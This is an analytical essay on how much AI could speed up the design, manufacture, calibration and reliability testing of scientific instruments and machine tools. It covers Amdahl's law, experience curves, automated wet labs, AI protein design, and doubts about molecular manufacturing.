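Developing a new tool involves designing it, making its parts, measuring and correcting them, and proving that the tool keeps working. Thinking faster saves time mainly in design, but thinking better could save time in all four steps.

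The time it takes to make parts depends on heat, force and chemistry. A cutter driven too fast overheats, and a large glass blank cracks if it cools too quickly. Thinking faster doesn't change these limits, but a better idea may replace the process altogether, as happened when opticians began making gratings with laser beams instead of a diamond.

Computers already take only moments to do the calculations for measuring and correcting a machine. Most of the time is spent letting the machine settle to a steady temperature and taking readings. Averaging out random errors takes many readings, but someone who found the cause of the errors could skip most of those readings.

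Testing reliability is the hardest part to speed up. Suppose a machine fails at random, on average once every M hours. Its chance of running t hours without failing is e^(−t/M), which falls to 5 per cent when t is about 3M. To be fairly sure that the machine averages at least 1,000 hours between failures, its makers therefore need about 3,000 hours of operation without a failure. That takes about four months with one machine, or about four days with 30 running at once.

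Extra machines don't help with wear, because running thirty mirrors for twelve days each doesn't show what happens to one mirror in a year. A finer gauge may help. If wear is steady and the gauge can detect a hundredth of the permitted amount, four days of running are enough to predict a year. But wear often speeds up, for example once a coating has worn through, and only a long run will reveal that.

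### If design took no time

Suppose a machine takes ten years to develop and design accounts for 40 per cent of that. If AI makes design instant, six years remain. More generally, if the whole development takes T years, design's share is s, and AI makes design f times faster:

new time = T × (1 − s + s/f)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. For a ten-year development it gives:

| Design's share | Design ten times faster | Design instant | Greatest possible speed-up |
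|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 years | 8 years | 1.25 times |
| 40% | 6.4 years | 6 years | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 4.6 years | 4 years | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2 years | 5 times |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1 year | 10 times |

Designing ten times faster saves nine-tenths of the time that faster design could save. If design takes 40 per cent of the project's time, an AI that designed a million times faster would finish less than five months sooner than one that designed ten times faster.

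Better design would probably reduce the other work too, though the table holds it constant. Suppose the ten years consist of twelve rounds of ten months, each with four months of design and six of making and testing. Instant design leaves twelve rounds of six months, the same six years as before. If better designs also halve the number of rounds, three years remain, and if three rounds are enough, the machine is ready in 18 months. The number of rounds an AI could skip therefore matters much more than its thinking speed.

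Greater intelligence could probably skip only some of the development. Even if Kinoshita had known all the physics of EUV lithography from the start, the work with suppliers and factories, which took from 1997 to 2019, would still have been necessary. Removing the earlier years would have cut the total by a third. An AI could also have shortened the later years, because some of that time went to design problems such as how to get more light from tin.

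### Tools and trials set the pace

In The Technium's *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues against the idea, which he calls thinkism, that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines an AI smarter than any human appearing in 2045 and expects not much to happen the next day. He argues that nobody can learn how cells age by reading everything already published, because the necessary data do not exist yet and the experiments to produce them take days, months or years. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

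The collider is Kelly's most relevant example because it is a scientific instrument. If an AI needs data from an instrument that nobody has built, it has to build the instrument using what people knew before they had the data.

Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that people have always used their newest tools to build the next ones, so machines that improve machines would be less of a break with the past than they seem. Because human designers are only one part of a large system, he expects that if a million times as many agents were writing software, hardware production and energy would soon limit them instead. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chipmaker Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster chips, then use computers with those chips to design the next ones. Intel has done this for decades without runaway growth.

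Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what AI can do. Instrument makers have also faced this limit. Even a better design might not have persuaded Chinese chipmakers to risk wafers on SMEE's lithography machine while they could still buy from ASML.

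A recent survey partly supports this view. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists save nearly seven hours a week by using AI and put most of that time back into research. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown over the previous two years, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who save time, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced.

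If AI raises a laboratory's supply of ideas from ten a month to fifteen, but the laboratory can test only ten, it will have 60 untested ideas after a year. The larger supply can still help, because the scientists can choose the best ten of fifteen each month and may get better results from the same number of tests. The survey cannot show whether this is happening. It covered 637 scientists recruited through online panels, which may have over-represented frequent users of AI, and it asked about research in general rather than toolmaking.

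Kapoor and colleagues themselves supply part of the best reply to this view. They complain that people often stop thinking once they have identified a bottleneck. In their example, drug trials take years, so the next question is whether simulation or different regulation could speed them up. The same reasoning applies to a year-long wear test or a mirror that takes a year to polish.

Some past delays happened because nobody had the right idea, even though the tools existed. Watt waited a long time for a good cylinder, although Wilkinson's boring mill required no new tools. Kelly's argument is strongest for living things, because nobody can speed up their metabolism, but many machine-building processes are slow only because nobody has found a quicker one. The Intel example is weak evidence about a loop without people, because people working at human speed have always been part of Intel's loop.

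### Designing the machines that make machines

Eric Drexler, who has written about advanced manufacturing since the 1980s, expects AI to contribute mostly by designing specialised production machines. In *Toward deep automation*, he compares two ways of doing a job that takes 1,000 separate motions. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots that each do the whole job, or it could pass the product along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much for the same money.

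Factories already use such chains for goods they make in very large numbers. For anything else, designing a thousand different devices is too expensive, and Drexler thinks AI will reduce this cost. A 2025 addendum to the essay quotes a BBC report about a Chinese company whose chess-playing robot would have cost around $40,000 because of its arm. The company's founder claims that AI help with the engineering cut this to $1,000. The example concerns the cost of machines rather than their accuracy, since a chess robot can be a millimetre out and still put a piece on the right square.

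Drexler adds the condition that existing tools must be able to make the designs. This is less restrictive than it sounds, since Maudslay and Whitworth showed that ordinary parts, cleverly arranged and corrected, can make a machine more accurate than the tools used to build it. An AI might find many more such arrangements. But the condition does limit designs in which a single part, such as an EUV mirror, has to be more accurate than any existing tool can make it. Drexler also counts assembling one-off machines among the hardest tasks to automate. He thinks this matters little because factories seldom do it, but developers of new instruments do it all the time.

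A better thinker could also learn more from each trial. Suppose one of 64 possible faults is spoiling a machine's accuracy. Checking them one at a time takes up to 63 tests. If each test can rule out half of the remaining faults, six tests are enough, because 2⁶ = 64. Fewer than six yes-or-no tests cannot guarantee an answer. But a gauge that can distinguish eight outcomes could identify the fault in two tests, since 8² = 64. Clever experiments and good measurement can therefore remove most of the tests, though not all.

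This calculation assumes that the true cause is on the list, and few people would have listed the control laser that warmed the air in MIT's ruling engine. A more intelligent investigator might have thought of it on the first day, but would also have listed many other causes that turned out not to matter, and would still have had to test them.

Supporters of this view disagree about how large the gain from better learning would be over time. One way to model it is with an experience curve, in which the cost of a product falls as a power of the number made so far:

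cost = C × Q^(−b)

Here C is the cost of the first unit and Q is the number made. If costs halve with every two doublings of Q, then b is 0.5. An AI that learned ten times as much from each unit would behave as if it had made 10Q of them. Costs would immediately fall by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and then decline along the same curve as before. Alternatively, the AI's advantage might keep growing, which would make the curve steeper. Engineers with a good theory often succeed on the first attempt where others need hundreds of failures. Someone who knows the strength of rope and the mechanics of a hanging load can build a safe footbridge without building any that collapse.

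Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The industrial explosion*, combines both halves of the argument and discusses the prospect with the philosopher Will MacAskill in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* How soon AI-run factories would go beyond existing methods depends on how many rounds of trials each improvement takes, a number that doubling-time models leave out.

### Machining, masks and optical instruments

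Programming a machine tool means choosing the cutters, the order of the cuts, and the speed and path of each one. Software has helped with this for decades, and Drexler thinks automating the rest is usually straightforward. The benefit depends on how many parts the shop makes. Suppose a bracket takes three hours to program, half an hour to cut and half an hour to inspect. If AI does the programming instantly, the first bracket takes one hour instead of four. In a batch of a thousand, those three hours are about 0.3 per cent of the work. Saving three hours also matters little for a telescope segment that takes 20 hours to grind and then needs polishing.

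AI can also help correct machine errors. Engineers have long trained neural networks that use readings from temperature sensors on a machine tool's frame to predict how far the tool will drift. The controller can then correct part of what looked like random scatter, which can make the machine more accurate than a fixed error map allows. But collecting the training data means warming and cooling the machine for many hours while measuring where the tool goes. The network also needs new data when the machine changes, for example after a repair.

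Lithography masks show that making one step much faster can shorten a long process only slightly. In 2023 the chip designer Nvidia introduced software that uses graphics processors to calculate a mask's corrections for diffraction, and said it would cut the computing time for a mask from two weeks to eight hours. A year later it added an AI model that proposes a nearly finished pattern, which doubled the speed again and made the calculation some 80 times faster than the original. But a wafer can spend six months in the factory, so the faster calculation saves about two weeks out of 28 for a new chip, or 7 per cent. Chipmakers may gain more by using the extra speed to calculate better masks, which print finer patterns with the machines they already own.

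Urania and later programs for designing interferometers have reduced the time it takes to find a promising layout. Somebody will have to build one of the layouts to show whether the programs also reduce the number of rounds needed to get a detector working.

### AI in the laboratory

Biology has gone further in connecting AI to physical experiments, partly because a laboratory can make and test a small sample in a few days. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes how the company asked its GPT-5 model to improve the efficiency of a standard procedure for copying DNA. People ran the experiments and returned the results. Over several rounds, the model found a new mechanism that made the procedure 79 times as efficient.

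GPT-5 later proposed mixtures for making a protein without living cells. Robots in a laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested them, and the model used the results to choose the next mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* reports a 40 per cent reduction in the protein's production cost. OpenAI regards iteration as the bottleneck in much of the life sciences, and automated laboratories are meant to remove it.

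Here the AI took part in making and measuring as well as design. But the researchers had picked an unusually convenient protein, which glows green, so a robot can quickly measure how much of it a mixture has made. When they tried twelve other proteins, a common detection method found only six of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. People still had to improve the protocols and handle the chemicals. An error in a unit conversion also filled one plate with only two sugars, so it made no protein and wasted a round of the experiment, whereas a similar mistake in software would waste only seconds.

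Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem" because a good answer is hard both to find and to verify. Zitnik (2026) makes a similar point in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, comparing biomedicine with mathematics, where a program can generate huge numbers of candidates and check each with almost no effort. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer.

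Toolmaking seems to lie between the two. An interferometer can check a mirror in minutes and show where the surface is wrong and by how much, which is far more informative than a pass or fail result. This is one reason to expect AI to do well at polishing and calibration. Testing whether a light source can run for a year is more like a clinical trial, because the result takes so long to arrive.

So far, scientists have used AI mainly for desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Liao and colleagues warn that speeding up some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain slow.

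### Starting from proteins

The third view is that a clever enough designer would not need better machine tools. In 1981 Drexler proposed that engineers could design proteins to serve as the first molecular machine parts, then use these to build parts from stronger materials. Two molecules with the same atoms bonded in the same way are identical, unlike two screws cut on the same lathe. A workshop that assembled molecules would therefore not need lead screws or scraped plates to make its smallest parts accurate. Living cells already do something similar without machine tools. Their ribosomes, which are molecular machines, link amino acids into proteins in the order that a gene specifies.

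A workshop of this kind would have to copy itself to be useful. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single device that placed a million atoms a second would take 1.6 billion years to build a gram. But if the device consisted of a billion atoms, it could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, and about 46 doublings, or 13 hours, would produce a gram of devices. Nobody has built one, but fast-growing bacteria divide about every 20 minutes, so some molecular machinery can copy itself about that fast.

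An early version of Yudkowsky's scenario, quoted in The Technium, is faster still, with a few hours for the AI to work out how proteins fold and two days for laboratories to deliver the ones it orders. Specialised AI has since become very good at predicting how proteins fold, but the rest of the scenario has not happened. This is only weak evidence against it, because predicting the shape of a natural protein is much easier than designing a set of proteins that forms a working machine.

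AI has also made recent progress on design. In October 2026 the University of Washington and Nvidia released RFD4-Proteina, a protein design model that succeeds five to ten times as often as earlier models on computational tests. In UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026), one scientist says that a few days' work with the model produced a pesticide-degrading enzyme that performs many times better than an earlier one that took months to design.

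A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that general-purpose models can also design proteins, using reasoning and code. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind five targets, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. According to 凤凰网's news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs (about 11 per cent) bound their targets. Each target had at least one success. RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had achieved 19 per cent in its original paper. In an easier task, GPT-6.2 redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new sequences worked.

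Suppose a simple molecular device needs ten joints, each formed by one protein binding another. If each joint design has an 11 per cent chance of working, the chance that all ten joints work on the first attempt is about one in four billion. But a laboratory can test the joints separately and run the tests side by side. If it tries 46 designs for each joint, or 460 in all, it has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a working design for every joint in a single round.

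The laboratory would then have to find out whether the ten joints work together, and it has no such shortcut for that. Binding is also a modest requirement. A protein can meet it by sticking to its target in a test tube, but a machine part also has to move and let go at the right time. OpenAI's result therefore shows that AI can design components that people can make and test within weeks, but it did not include a test of the machine itself.

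### Doubts about the chemistry

Critics of the molecular route concede that proteins can form machines, as they do in every cell. But they think it would probably take years of experiments to get from protein machines to the stiff, dry machinery, made of something like diamond, that would outperform ordinary manufacturing.

Part of the difficulty is calculation. Density functional theory, the usual way to simulate chemical bonds, takes computing time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so simulating 10,000 atoms takes about a million times as long as simulating 100. Its standard forms also handle van der Waals forces poorly. These weak attractions between neighbouring molecules matter a great deal for tiny parts that slide past each other. Atoms on the surfaces of silicon and gold rearrange themselves in ways that calculations using little computing time can miss, so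 a part might not keep its designed shape. Critics also say that some proposed reactions for building diamond looked right in simulation but went differently in the laboratory.

A very capable AI could get around some of this difficulty. Researchers already train neural networks to approximate the demanding calculations with a small fraction of the computation. An AI could also choose designs that depend only on well-understood effects and leave a wide margin for error. Engineers built bridges this way long before they could calculate every stress, and protein designers succeed without simulating every electron.

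But protein design models learned from the structures of more than 200,000 proteins and related molecules, which biologists measured over several decades. No comparable collection exists for diamond machinery, because nobody has made any. A network trained on familiar molecules may give confident but wrong answers about unfamiliar ones. Only experiments would show which answers are wrong, and few laboratories are equipped to do them. The molecular route may therefore start very quickly with proteins, then slow down once it moves beyond the materials that biologists have already measured.

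Some supporters of atomically precise manufacturing expect other advances to come first. Forethought places it in the last of three phases, after robots have taken over factories. Drexler's *Toward deep automation* leaves out manufacturing at the limits of physics, which he calls a realistic distraction.

Most scientific instruments also need parts much larger than a molecule. If a metre-long row were built from a billion blocks, each a nanometre long with a random error of 0.01 nanometres, its length would typically be off by about 0.3 micrometres, far too much for a telescope mirror. In a solid bar, the errors of many side-by-side rows would partly average out, but thermal expansion would affect every row alike. Even a metre of diamond grows by about a micrometre when it warms by one degree. A molecular workshop that made telescope mirrors would still need a steady temperature and an interferometer.
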